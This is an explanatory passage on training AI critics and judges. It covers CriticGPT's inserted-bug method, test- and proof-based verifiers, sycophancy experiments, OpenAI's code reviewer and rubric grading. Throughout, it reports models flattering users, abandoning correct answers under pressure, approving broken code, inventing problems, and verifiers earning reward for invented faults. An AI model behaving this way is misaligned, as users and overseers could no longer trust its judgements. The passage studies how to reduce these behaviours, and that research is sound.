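
1. The team took a user's programming question and ChatGPT's answer from the data used to train ChatGPT.
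2. A contractor edited the code to insert one or more subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. The contractor ran an existing critic on the altered code three times, to check that it missed each bug at least once. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The team also updated the critic twice during the project, so many of the bugs had to get past an early CriticGPT.
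4. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code without being told where each came from. Three came from models, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it named the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained trivial complaints or invented problems, how concise it was, and how good it was overall.
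5. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic against it in the usual way.

The inserted bug is ground truth, but it affects the critic only through the contractor's ratings. The reward model learned to predict which critique the contractor ranked higher overall, so a critique that names the bug can still score below one that is better written. The reward model also learned from as much of ChatGPT's ordinary rating data as the computing budget allowed, so its scores partly reflect what people like in a chatbot's answers.

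The contractor's knowledge of the bug changes what the critic has to do to earn approval. In ordinary preference training, a model can please a rater by agreeing with an opinion stated in the prompt. Here the rater is a contractor who believes a particular line is broken, and that belief isn't in the prompt. The critic is still rewarded for agreeing with the rater, but it can only do so by finding the bug in the code.

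If a critique makes five remarks and one describes the inserted bug, the contractor can confirm that remark in seconds, but the other four are as hard to check as before. Inserted bugs therefore help raters judge a critic's recall more than its precision, the share of its reported faults that are real. Consistent with this, contractors agreed with one another much more about whether a critique named the known bug than about whether it contained trivial complaints or missed something serious.

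Contractors also rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. Hiding who or what wrote each critique can't have helped much, since each contractor had just written one of the four. In the final evaluations, OpenAI made sure that nobody rated their own work.

CriticGPT was only partly separate from the assistant. It was trained as a critic, but it started from the same weights as the ChatGPT models in the study, so it probably shared many of their blind spots.

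### Trading missed bugs against false alarms

A critic that lists more problems will catch more real ones and also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade with a search procedure that runs when the critic is in use and needs no further training. Each critique consists of passages highlighted in the code, with a comment on each. The search forces the critic to begin a highlight and samples four versions of what comes next. It keeps the two versions that the reward model scores highest, forces another highlight onto each, and samples four continuations of both. After four rounds it has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

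score = reward + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

Take a program with four real faults and three candidate critiques. The figures here are invented.

| Critique | Passages highlighted | Real faults among them | Reward | Score, modifier 0 | Score, modifier 0.2 | Score, modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | **2.0** | 3.2 |
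| Long | 7 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | **3.8** |

With a modifier of zero, the search picks the short critique, which finds two of the four faults and raises no false alarms. At 0.2 it picks the medium one, which finds three faults and raises one false alarm. At 0.5 it picks the long one, which finds all four faults but raises three false alarms.

The length term rewards every highlight equally, whether or not the complaint is true. Only the reward model penalizes false complaints, and it learned to do so from the ratings that the inserted bugs improved least. OpenAI mostly used a setting that produced four highlights on average, and didn't know which setting would help raters most. The search forces at least one highlight, so even a perfect program would get a complaint, and the output can't show whether code is good.

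In one published example, CriticGPT made both a valid criticism and an unwarranted one. A user had asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name began the same way would also pass the check, which is a real security hole. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked for anything else.

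### What the critic found

On naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. This measures approval, but the contractors had a description of a known bug in front of them. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. However, they made fewer comments than the models, and some didn't know the software libraries involved.

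An earlier contractor had already spotted and clearly described each of the natural errors, so the comparison leaves out errors that people tend to miss, where a critic would be most useful.

For inserted bugs, model critiques were preferred to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, but so did ChatGPT, which had only been prompted to act as a critic. Much of the lead over people therefore came from GPT-4 itself, and comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT better isolates the effect of the extra training. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of natural errors to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, partly because CriticGPT invented fewer problems and made fewer trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues roughly estimate that matching CriticGPT's detection of inserted bugs with a larger model alone would take about 30 times as much pre-training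 compute.

CriticGPT still raised many more false alarms than human reviewers did. When reviewers edited its critiques, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's. The main improvement was that they contained fewer invented problems, though still more than reviewers produced alone. Contractors preferred the edited critiques to unaided human ones in 60% of cases, which is no better than the 63% for CriticGPT's own critiques.

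The most direct evidence that inserting bugs helps is that critics OpenAI trained only on unaltered code did much worse, on natural errors as well as inserted ones. GPT-4 graded this comparison, and the gap was large enough that the team didn't pay for human grading. McAleese and colleagues suspect that without a known bug, contractors disagreed too much about which critique was better, which gave the reward model poor training data. Another possible explanation is that inserting bugs meant far more of the training programs contained a serious fault. Training another critic on the same altered programs, with raters who didn't know where the bugs were, would separate these two explanations.

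OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most were non-code answers, which CriticGPT hadn't been trained to assess. When CriticGPT identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time.

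These two percentages have different denominators. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from re-rating flawless answers in general. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, the confirmed problems would make up 6% of the whole set, no more than a second rating found, though the critic would still have shown reviewers where to look. However, nobody had planted errors in these answers, so the contractors had no known error to check the critique against, and some may simply have believed it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about an invented problem.

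One experiment did measure whether critiques made people's judgements more accurate. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, only one of which passed all the official tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques of both solutions, written by an early version of the critic without the search procedure, didn't significantly help. The team had sampled many attempts to get these solutions and suspects that a single critique wasn't enough to find their flaws. A critic that catches more inserted bugs therefore doesn't necessarily help people reach the right verdict.

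### Inserted bugs and natural ones

Contractors deliberately made the inserted bugs hard to find. These bugs were more severe on average than the natural errors and harder for people to spot, and some kinds of natural error were rare among them. CriticGPT learned to leave many of those kinds out of its critiques. Without the search procedure, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural errors, although it was better than a version of ChatGPT with a more comparable amount of training.

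Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, show how badly this kind of training can transfer. They inserted errors into worked solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles, then trained three small models to recognise and correct them. One model noticed 94% of inserted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of the natural errors made by a copy that had trained on clean solutions. For another model, the rate fell from 83% to 20% on multiplication, even though the program that generated the inserted errors could reproduce at least 95% of the models' own multiplication mistakes exactly. Wu and colleagues think random insertion doesn't capture how natural errors depend on the context in which a model makes them.

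Those models had about a billion parameters and were correcting solutions as they wrote them, so a large, separate critic may do better. Similar evidence comes from training models to repair code. *BugPilot* (2025) compared deliberately inserted bugs with bugs that AI coding agents had caused by accident during development work. It reported that the accidental bugs gave 2% better results with half as many training examples.

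McAleese and colleagues proposed training a model to insert the errors, which might make the inserted errors more like those a model makes naturally. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical reasoning, with two copies of a small model playing against each other. One copy rewrites a correct step so that it contains an error, and the other, the critic, tries to detect it. To confirm that the error matters, another model repeatedly finishes the solution from both versions of the step. The pair counts only if at least 75% of attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the altered one. The critic also sees correct steps. It gains a point for each correct judgement and loses one for each mistake, including false alarms.

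After two rounds of this game, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a set of solutions that people had checked step by step. No person rated the critiques during the game, so the critic could not earn reward by pleasing a rater. But the check requires a problem with a known answer, and OpenAI wanted a method that would also work on open-ended tasks. Both copies had also first learned from errors that people had labelled, which may have helped the results carry over to solutions without inserted errors.

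The CriticGPT study was also limited to short programs, typically a few hundred *tokens* (words or pieces of words), each in a single block of code. The team didn't study bugs spread across many lines or several files. OpenAI's later code reviewers built on the method, but Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT itself wasn't suitable for practical use.

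### The missing test of the user's opinion

None of the CriticGPT experiments varied what the user believed about the code. Almost all of the code came from ChatGPT, so the critic rarely had to say that a person's own work was broken. The critic wasn't blinded to the user's question, but users wrote it before they saw the answer, so it could rarely have included their opinion of the code. The critic could therefore learn to find bugs without learning to ignore an author who insists the code is correct.

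The results are therefore direct evidence about error detection but only indirect evidence about approval-driven bias. The indirect evidence has some weight because the training rewarded finding a fault that existed regardless of what anyone said about it. A critic trained this way may rely more on the code and less on the message around it. It might equally return to its earlier behavior as an assistant once a user states an opinion.

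The code-smell experiment from the first section did vary the user's opinion, for example by having the user claim complete confidence that the code was clean. In the worst case, ordinary models went along with such claims more than 90% of the time, according to *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*. But the biased prompts also told the model to report a severity of "none", so some of this agreement was obedience to an instruction. A cleaner test would include the user's opinion without that instruction.

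OpenAI's method suits such a test because every altered program has an original without the inserted bug. A researcher could pair both versions with a user who is sure the code is fine, a user who suspects a bug, and a user who gives no opinion. If the critic finds 80% of the inserted bugs when the user gives no opinion and 60% when the user is confident, the user's confidence has lowered recall by 20 points. The originals would test for the opposite bias, in which a user's suspicion leads the critic to report bugs that aren't there. The researcher would need to check the originals first, since ChatGPT's code often has bugs of its own. Running the same test on the model before it was trained as a critic would show whether training on inserted bugs made it more independent of the user or only better at finding bugs.

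## Critics trained and checked against tests, proofs and outcomes

OpenAI's contractors knew where each inserted bug was, but CriticGPT was still rewarded for writing critiques that they ranked highly. For code and mathematics, developers can often train a critic without human raters, because what anyone thinks of the author doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a step. The critic can be rewarded for predicting the test result, finding the step that the checker rejects, or writing a critique that helps another model fix the work. Praising broken code then lowers the critic's reward, even if the praise would be welcome.

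### Predicting whether code passes its tests

Models that haven't been trained as critics can be very lenient judges of code, even when the prompt gives no sign of what a user hopes to hear. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) showed the open model Qwen3-30B the records of 43,445 attempts by a coding agent to fix software problems, and asked whether each attempt had succeeded. The code had failed its tests in 14,704 cases, and the model identified 51 of them. Hu and Chong then trained the model on examples with explanations, and afterwards with reinforcement learning that added one point for agreeing with the tests and subtracted one otherwise. The trained model caught 64% of the failures and still approved 85% of the successes. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 78%, though a judge that approved everything would have scored 66%.

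*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a critic alongside the model that writes the code. Both start from the same model, and each has its own small set of extra weights. One round of training has five steps.

1. The coder writes eight programs for the same task.
2. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running code, runs hidden tests on each program. It records whether the program passed and, if not, how it failed, for example by timing out.
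3. The critic reads the task and each program, writes a short diagnosis, and gives a probability that the program passes.
4. Training adjusts the critic to give the true result a higher probability, to score passing programs at least 0.2 above failing ones, and to name the right type of failure.
5. Training adjusts the coder towards the programs that passed, and also uses the critic's scores to the extent that they agree with the tests.

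The last step uses the formula

training signal = A + 0.5 × ρ × S.

A is the number of standard deviations by which a program's test result lies above or below the group's average, and S is the same measure for the critic's score. The rank correlation ρ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the critic's ordering of the programs matches the test results. The example below uses invented scores for four programs and has a ρ of about 0.89.

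| Tests | Critic's score | A | S | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | +1 | +1.4 | +1.63 |
| Pass | 0.6 | +1 | +0.2 | +1.09 |
| Fail | 0.5 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.09 |
| Fail | 0.2 | −1 | −1.4 | −1.63 |

If the critic's scores were unrelated to the results, ρ would be about zero and only the tests would count. If the critic ranked the programs in reverse order, both ρ and S would change sign, and the coder would receive the same signal as in the table. This check keeps the critic from becoming one more rater for the coder to please. It can't help when all the programs fail, because then there is no correlation to compute.

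A critic that Cao and He prompted but did not train wrote fluent comments but often predicted that plausible wrong programs would pass. It scored a passing program above a failing one 60.4% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the trained critic. Training also cut the average gap between predicted and actual pass rates from 21 percentage points to 6. The coder solved 48.3% of problems on average, against 44.9% for one trained on test results alone and 46.0% for one that used the critic's scores unconditionally. The trained critic still misranks about a quarter of pairs of passing and failing programs, so it shouldn't make the final choice. In use, it ranks the candidates, and the sandbox then tests the top three.

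### Checking proofs and the critic's own claims

A critic can give the right verdict for an invented reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this problem in training a critic of mathematical proofs, which it calls a verifier. Mathematicians had scored model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had fatal flaws. The verifier read a proof, listed its faults and predicted the score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was the prediction. A verifier that correctly gave a proof 0 therefore earned the full reward even if the fault it described didn't exist.

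Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. It learned from mathematicians' grades of the verifier's critiques. The reward became

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where m is the meta-verifier's grade for the critique, from 0 to 1. A correct score supported only by an invented fault might now earn nothing. The average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier awarded those grades after training had rewarded the verifier for satisfying it, so part of the rise may reflect the meta-verifier's preferences.

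The same two checks later replaced the mathematicians. For each new proof, the system generated several critiques and ran several meta-verifications on every critique that reported a fault, with a vote deciding whether the critique stood. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score survived the vote, the proof received that score. If no reported fault survived, the proof received a score of 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or dropped from the data. The last two rounds of training used no human labels. The method still started from human ratings, but these came from experts who judged the correctness of proofs they had not written.

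DeepSeek also trained its proof-writing model to assess its own proofs. Before this training, when asked to write and assess a proof in one answer, the model tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the quality of the self-assessment. A proof that scored zero therefore received a reward of 0.24 if the model described its faults accurately, and nothing if the model claimed it was perfect.

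Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, replaced expert scores with Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Claude models wrote every step of a proof in both ordinary mathematical prose and Lean's language, without seeing Lean's response. The first step that Lean rejected, and every step after it, counted as incorrect. Another model call tried to screen out rejections caused only by faulty Lean code. This produced 152,005 labelled steps without human annotation, and the verifier trained on them reads only the prose. For a proof that contains an error, its reward is

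0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of incorrect steps rejected) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right.

If the last two of six steps are wrong, a verifier that rejects only the sixth scores 0.7 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.65. Approving every step scores 0 and rejecting every step scores 0.3, so a verifier gains little by being uniformly lenient or harsh.

After this training, a small open model labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs. The figure was 60.3% for the same model trained on an older set of human labels and 48.2% without training. The human labels gave better results on one of the five benchmarks, which consists of short solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't have a model label the same proofs, so some of the advantage may come from practising on proofs and not from Lean. Training on final answers raised the model's success at solving problems from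 30.0% to 47.5% but didn't make it better at checking them.

Lean checks the formal step reliably, but its result is used to label the accompanying sentence, which doesn't always match the formal step. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 rejected steps in each of the two most common categories of mathematical error, without seeing the labels, and judged 13 of the 30 sound in each category. A verifier trained on these labels therefore sometimes loses reward for accepting a valid step. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) avoids the mismatch by training a model to predict Lean's response to the formal proof itself. In one published example, the model located the rejected step but gave a less specific reason than Lean.

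### Rewarding a critique for the revision it produces

A developer can also have another model revise the work in response to a critique, and reward the critic if the revision is better. *Critique-RL* (2025) first trains the critic to tell good answers from bad ones and then rewards it for helpful critiques as well, so that it doesn't lose the first ability while learning the second.

A critic can earn this reward for a bug it never noticed, because a vague remark such as "check the boundary cases" may lead a capable reviser to find it. In tests on creative writing and research reports, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) found that the same feedback could produce substantially different revisions, so the critic's reward depends partly on the reviser. A critic that correctly reports that a theorem is false also earns nothing if no revision can rescue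 the proof, so training only on revisions does little to teach a critic to tell a user to abandon the work.

The method also needs a way to score the revision. Summaries have no tests, so *Critique-RL* treated a reward model's scores for the original and the revision as ground truth. This can bring people's approval back into the training.

### Correct answers under pressure from the user

Few of these experiments included a user with an opinion. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did, but its models defended their own answers and didn't assess the user's work. A model answered a multiple-choice science question, received a message that opposed the answer, supported it or neutrally asked for a check, and then answered again. The messages contained no facts about the question. The reward depended on both answers: 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a correct one, −0.1 for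 staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a correct answer. The table gives averages over three sets of questions for a 9-billion-parameter model, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers abandoned | Accuracy after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
| Weighted reward for the change, focused on the second answer | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
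| The same, plus a model that settles the final answer | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model switch answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, without improving accuracy. Rewarding the change itself improved accuracy and made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer. The complete system was the most accurate, but it abandoned correct answers more often than the untrained model did. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose a model that abandons more correct answers after a user's message.

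A plain reward for correctness can work better when the user's claim is already in the question. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a model's sycophancy score on true-or-false items fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy with the user's statement present rose from 80% to 93%. The main method rewarded models by comparing their answers and predictions, without using the correct answers. Training on the correct answers did equally well.

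A model that changes its answers less often may simply have a stronger initial preference for them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model preferred its own answer before the user spoke and how much the user's claim weakened that preference. Later training stages made the initial preference 2 to 20 times as strong, depending on the model and the questions. The finished models therefore switched less often, although the user's claim shifted their preferences at least as much as at earlier stages. As with the stubborn models described earlier, a stronger initial preference makes a model less likely to abandon wrong answers as well as right ones.

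### OpenAI's code reviewer

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described a critic in daily use, a version of OpenAI's coding model Codex that comments on pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). GPT-5 found many serious problems when it saw only the changed lines, but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code. Further training for code review improved it again.

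The team wants the reviewer to make the comments that maximise

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The figures below are invented and are measured in minutes of a developer's time. Checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and the trust lost through a false alarm counts as another 15.

| Comment | Chance it is right | Saving if right | Value of posting it |
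|---|---|---|---|
| Probable bug | 80% | 60 | 48 − 10 − 3 = +35 |
| Doubtful bug | 30% | 60 | 18 − 10 − 10.5 = −2.5 |
| Typo in a private notebook | 100% | 2 | 2 − 10 − 0 = −8 |
| Possible security hole | 5% | 3,000 | 150 − 10 − 14.25 = +125.75 |

By this formula, the reviewer should report a possible security hole even if it is probably a false alarm, but leave out a typo even if it is certain. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

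OpenAI also uses automated checks to train code-writing models, but it doesn't deploy them as the reviewer. During training, a missed bug matters more than a false alarm, so an oversensitive check is acceptable. The check may also have extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to work with incomplete specifications, avoid assuming it knows what the developer intended, and keep the developer's trust. Trębacz and colleagues add that a code-writing model trained too hard to satisfy a single shared verifier might pick up habits, such as excessive caution, that would also make its reviews worse.

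The need for trust could let user approval influence the reviewer again. The formula depends on whether a comment is correct, but in deployment OpenAI mostly observes how developers respond. It reports that authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments and that over 80% of reactions were positive. In a talk on the system, Trębacz said that such responses can also supply extra training signals. If they do, a true comment that the author dismisses will count against the reviewer just as a false one would. Trębacz also described several comments that looked wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour of investigation, and an immediate thumbs-down would have recorded each of them as an error.

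Acting on a comment is better evidence than a reaction because the author has to understand the complaint and edit the code, which few people would do out of politeness. Developers also mostly want to hear about real bugs, so their approval follows correctness more closely than a poet's might. But authors often had Codex make the change for them, which makes agreeing easier. The measure also ignores bugs the reviewer never mentioned, so a reviewer tuned to it could score better by raising only what authors readily accept. The number of bug fixes needed after a change goes live would depend less on anyone's opinion. Trębacz and colleagues say that such fixes have become less common, but give no figures.

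Comments on changes written entirely by Codex led to an edit 46% of the time, compared with 53% for human-written changes. The comments on AI-written code may be less accurate, since the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model and may share blind spots. In a separate test, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code. But the people responsible for AI-written changes may know or care less about the code. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

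### Invalid comments and faulty tests

Developers may also act on comments that are wrong, because a false claim about code can be hard to recognise. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,199 review comments on open-source projects, 435 of them invalid. The researchers made most of the invalid ones by altering real comments, for example by reversing a claim or attaching it to a different part of the change. The models judging the comments could search the repository for evidence. The best general model, GLM-5.3, accepted 98.7% of the valid comments in the test set but recognised only 20.8% of the invalid ones. A smaller model trained for the task accepted just as many valid comments and recognised more of the invalid ones, but still only 37.7%.

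Tests can also be wrong. An earlier audit of two public collections found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied how training on faulty tests affects models, and registered the main hypotheses in advance. The study trained two copies of a small model to write code for the same 250 tasks. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about 105 tests per task.

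Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that 47.6% were actually wrong. In most of the rest, the mismatch came from the tests. On new tasks, the copy trained on the weaker, original tests ended only 0.2 percentage points behind. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. The models wrote code rather than criticising it. A weak test could do more harm to a critic's training, because the critic loses reward every time it correctly reports a bug that the test misses.

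Tests can also enforce requirements that nobody stated. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave a model from one developer programs written by another developer's model. Each program had passed its visible tests, and the auditor had to find those that failed hidden ones. Over eight readings, the auditor caught 30.0% of the faulty programs and flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Of 57 faulty programs that several auditors had all missed, two model raters judged that 44 had specifications that did not settle what the program should do, so a critic could miss the fault without overlooking anything.

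Dong also compared an automatic check with a model auditor on scientific reports. The check traced every reported number to its source and flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their data or run logs. It flagged none of the 25 reports whose false result also appeared in both the data and the logs. The model auditor flagged 23 of those, which is a reason to use both.

### When a weaker model can check a stronger one

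Users increasingly rely on models that are better at the work than the people or models reviewing it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked when a weaker reviewer can judge a stronger coding agent. They used 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix real software problems, and 101 of those attempts had failed. The most common fault was an omission, which is hard to see in a list of changes. In one case, the code had to reject any value other than true or false. The fix looked right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the code still accepted 1.

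On a smaller development set, an 8-billion-parameter reviewer that saw only the changed code approved all nine omissions. Organising the evidence without checking it mostly made reviewers harsher. For example, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the bad fixes but also rejected 86% of the good ones. When the team added the official test results for the remaining 122 attempts, five of six reviewers caught more bad fixes and rejected fewer good ones, and two classified every attempt correctly. These results are an upper limit, because the same tests had determined which fixes counted as correct.

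Without the official tests, the team had a model write new ones and kept only those that failed on the unfixed code. Together with automatic checks for coding errors, this procedure caught 76% of the bad fixes but also rejected 66% of the good ones, too many for practical use. Larger reviewers weren't consistently better. A weaker model can check a stronger one when an independent test settles the exact point in dispute, but producing such tests is still the main difficulty.

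### Essays, plans and moral disputes

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether training on tests or proofs makes a critic less swayed by the user when it judges an essay, a plan or a moral dispute. The indirect evidence is mixed. Lean's labels improved a model's judgement of proofs in ordinary prose, including competition proofs that people had graded, but learning to solve mathematical problems didn't carry over to checking solutions. Xu and colleagues tested only questions with fixed answers, and CriticGPT's trial on answers other than code didn't test the effect of varying the user's opinion.

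Researchers could test whether training on test results makes a model's essay marks less sensitive to a user's claim of authorship. They would have the model mark the same essays with and without "I wrote this" in the prompt, and check whether the phrase changes the marks less after training than before.

Training a critic to mark essays accurately is harder, because human markers may not agree on which essays are better. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found an average rank correlation of only 0.054 between pairs of human markers on short physics essays, where zero means no agreement. Showing models marked examples moved their average mark closer to the human average but didn't help them tell better essays from worse ones. A critic could still learn from questions about an essay that have definite answers, such as whether a quotation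 matches its source.

The outcomes of some plans are known quickly. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains critics to pick promising machine-learning ideas before anyone runs the experiments. A plan to open a restaurant, by contrast, may take years to succeed or fail, and luck affects the result. Data on such outcomes would also be one-sided, because people mostly carry out the plans they like, and nobody learns how the rejected ones would have turned out.

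When friends quarrel, no later event shows who was in the wrong. A developer could train a critic on the majority verdicts of a forum that judges such quarrels, like the one on Reddit, and the critic might then depend less on what the user hopes to hear. But the forum's verdict is also a form of approval, given by strangers who have usually heard only one side.

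## Judging by rubric

A rubric builds an essay's mark out of narrow questions, such as whether the essay quotes its sources accurately. Before the judge sees the work, somebody writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight. The judge decides whether the work meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of those it meets:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where each w is a weight and each v is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call yes-or-no rubrics atomic, to distinguish them from analytic rubrics, which grade each quality on a scale.

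Take an essay arguing that a town should close its centre to cars, marked out of ten.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States its main claim in the first paragraph | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Quotes its sources accurately | 3 | No | 0 |
| Answers at least one objection | 3 | No | 0 |
| Gives a source for every figure | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Stays under 1,000 words | 1 | Yes | 1 |

The essay scores 4, and the user then says that she spent a month on it and is very proud of it. A judge that gives a single overall mark could raise the score to 7 and call the essay promising without writing anything a reader could show to be false. Under the rubric, a better impression of the essay changes the score only if it changes a particular verdict. To reach 7, the judge would have to record that the essay answers an objection when it doesn't, or that the quotations are accurate when one isn't,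 and anyone with the essay and its sources could catch either mistake.

The rubric also divides the approval-driven bias by criterion. The total bias is the sum of

wₖ × (vₖ with the cue − vₖ without it),

so a designer who runs paired prompts can see which verdicts moved as well as how far the score did.

### Vague criteria and graded scales

If "Shows insight" replaces "Answers at least one objection", the bias can come back, because the judge can score its overall impression under that criterion. Suppose the judge finds insight in 20% of runs without the cue and 80% with it. The average score then rises by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points, and no reader can prove any verdict wrong.

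The rubrics in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, use criteria that are clear, test one thing each, can be judged met or unmet, and don't depend on one another. "Reaches a conclusion that none of its sources states" comes closer to this standard than "Shows insight", but it is narrower, and a dull essay could meet it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, found that judges working from a rubric tend to overlook qualities it doesn't mention, so deleting every criterion that is hard to check makes judges more likely to miss the qualities those criteria covered. One compromise is to report the overall impression separately and leave it out of the total.

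Graded scales give the judge more freedom than yes-or-no questions. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on its five official criteria, each worth up to 200 points. The models' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it, although all the models correlated about equally well with the human marks. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points.

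In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges agreed much more closely when they used yes-or-no checklists than when they graded from 1 to 5. Three Claude models judged security reports, some with planted flaws. With a hand-written checklist, where a report had to pass every check, the models passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports. With 1-to-5 grades, where only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. Judges from other developers might have agreed less on the checklist.

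The way a scale is numbered can affect the verdict. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed scales so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. Gemma 4 31B gave a summary the same score 97.7% of the time when it repeated the original test, but only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. The study tested seven judges on five benchmarks, and in 30 of the 35 combinations, reversal lowered agreement by more than 2 percentage points beyond ordinary run-to-run variation.

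### One criterion at a time or the whole list

Even clear criteria don't guarantee independent verdicts. In the halo effect, which researchers first described in human ratings a century ago, a marker's overall impression affects the marks for separate qualities. An elegantly written essay may get credit for evidence it lacks. If a user's pride in her essay improves the judge's overall impression, several marks could rise at once.

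Sunkavalli measured the halo as the correlation between a judge's marks for different criteria after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and the judge's severity. This correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. When six of the cheaper models marked each criterion in a separate call, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Human markers also show halo. On two sets of English essays that trained people had marked for the same qualities, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human markers.

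Separate calls can't remove the halo entirely, because the judge still reads the whole essay each time. Some evidence also suggests that models don't represent the criteria very separately. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) reports altering the internal activity of 25 models along directions associated with particular essay criteria. This changed the scores for five of the six criteria, but the direction that matched an essay's weakness worked barely better than one for another criterion.

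Judging the whole list at once can also cause rubric interference, where the verdict on one criterion depends on which others are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judging each criterion in a separate call with judging them all in one call. On medical answers with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways 88.7% of the time, but every verdict matched for only 36% of the answers. This is roughly what we would expect if verdicts changed independently, since ten verdicts with an 88.7% chance of matching would all match about 30% of the time. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the difference.

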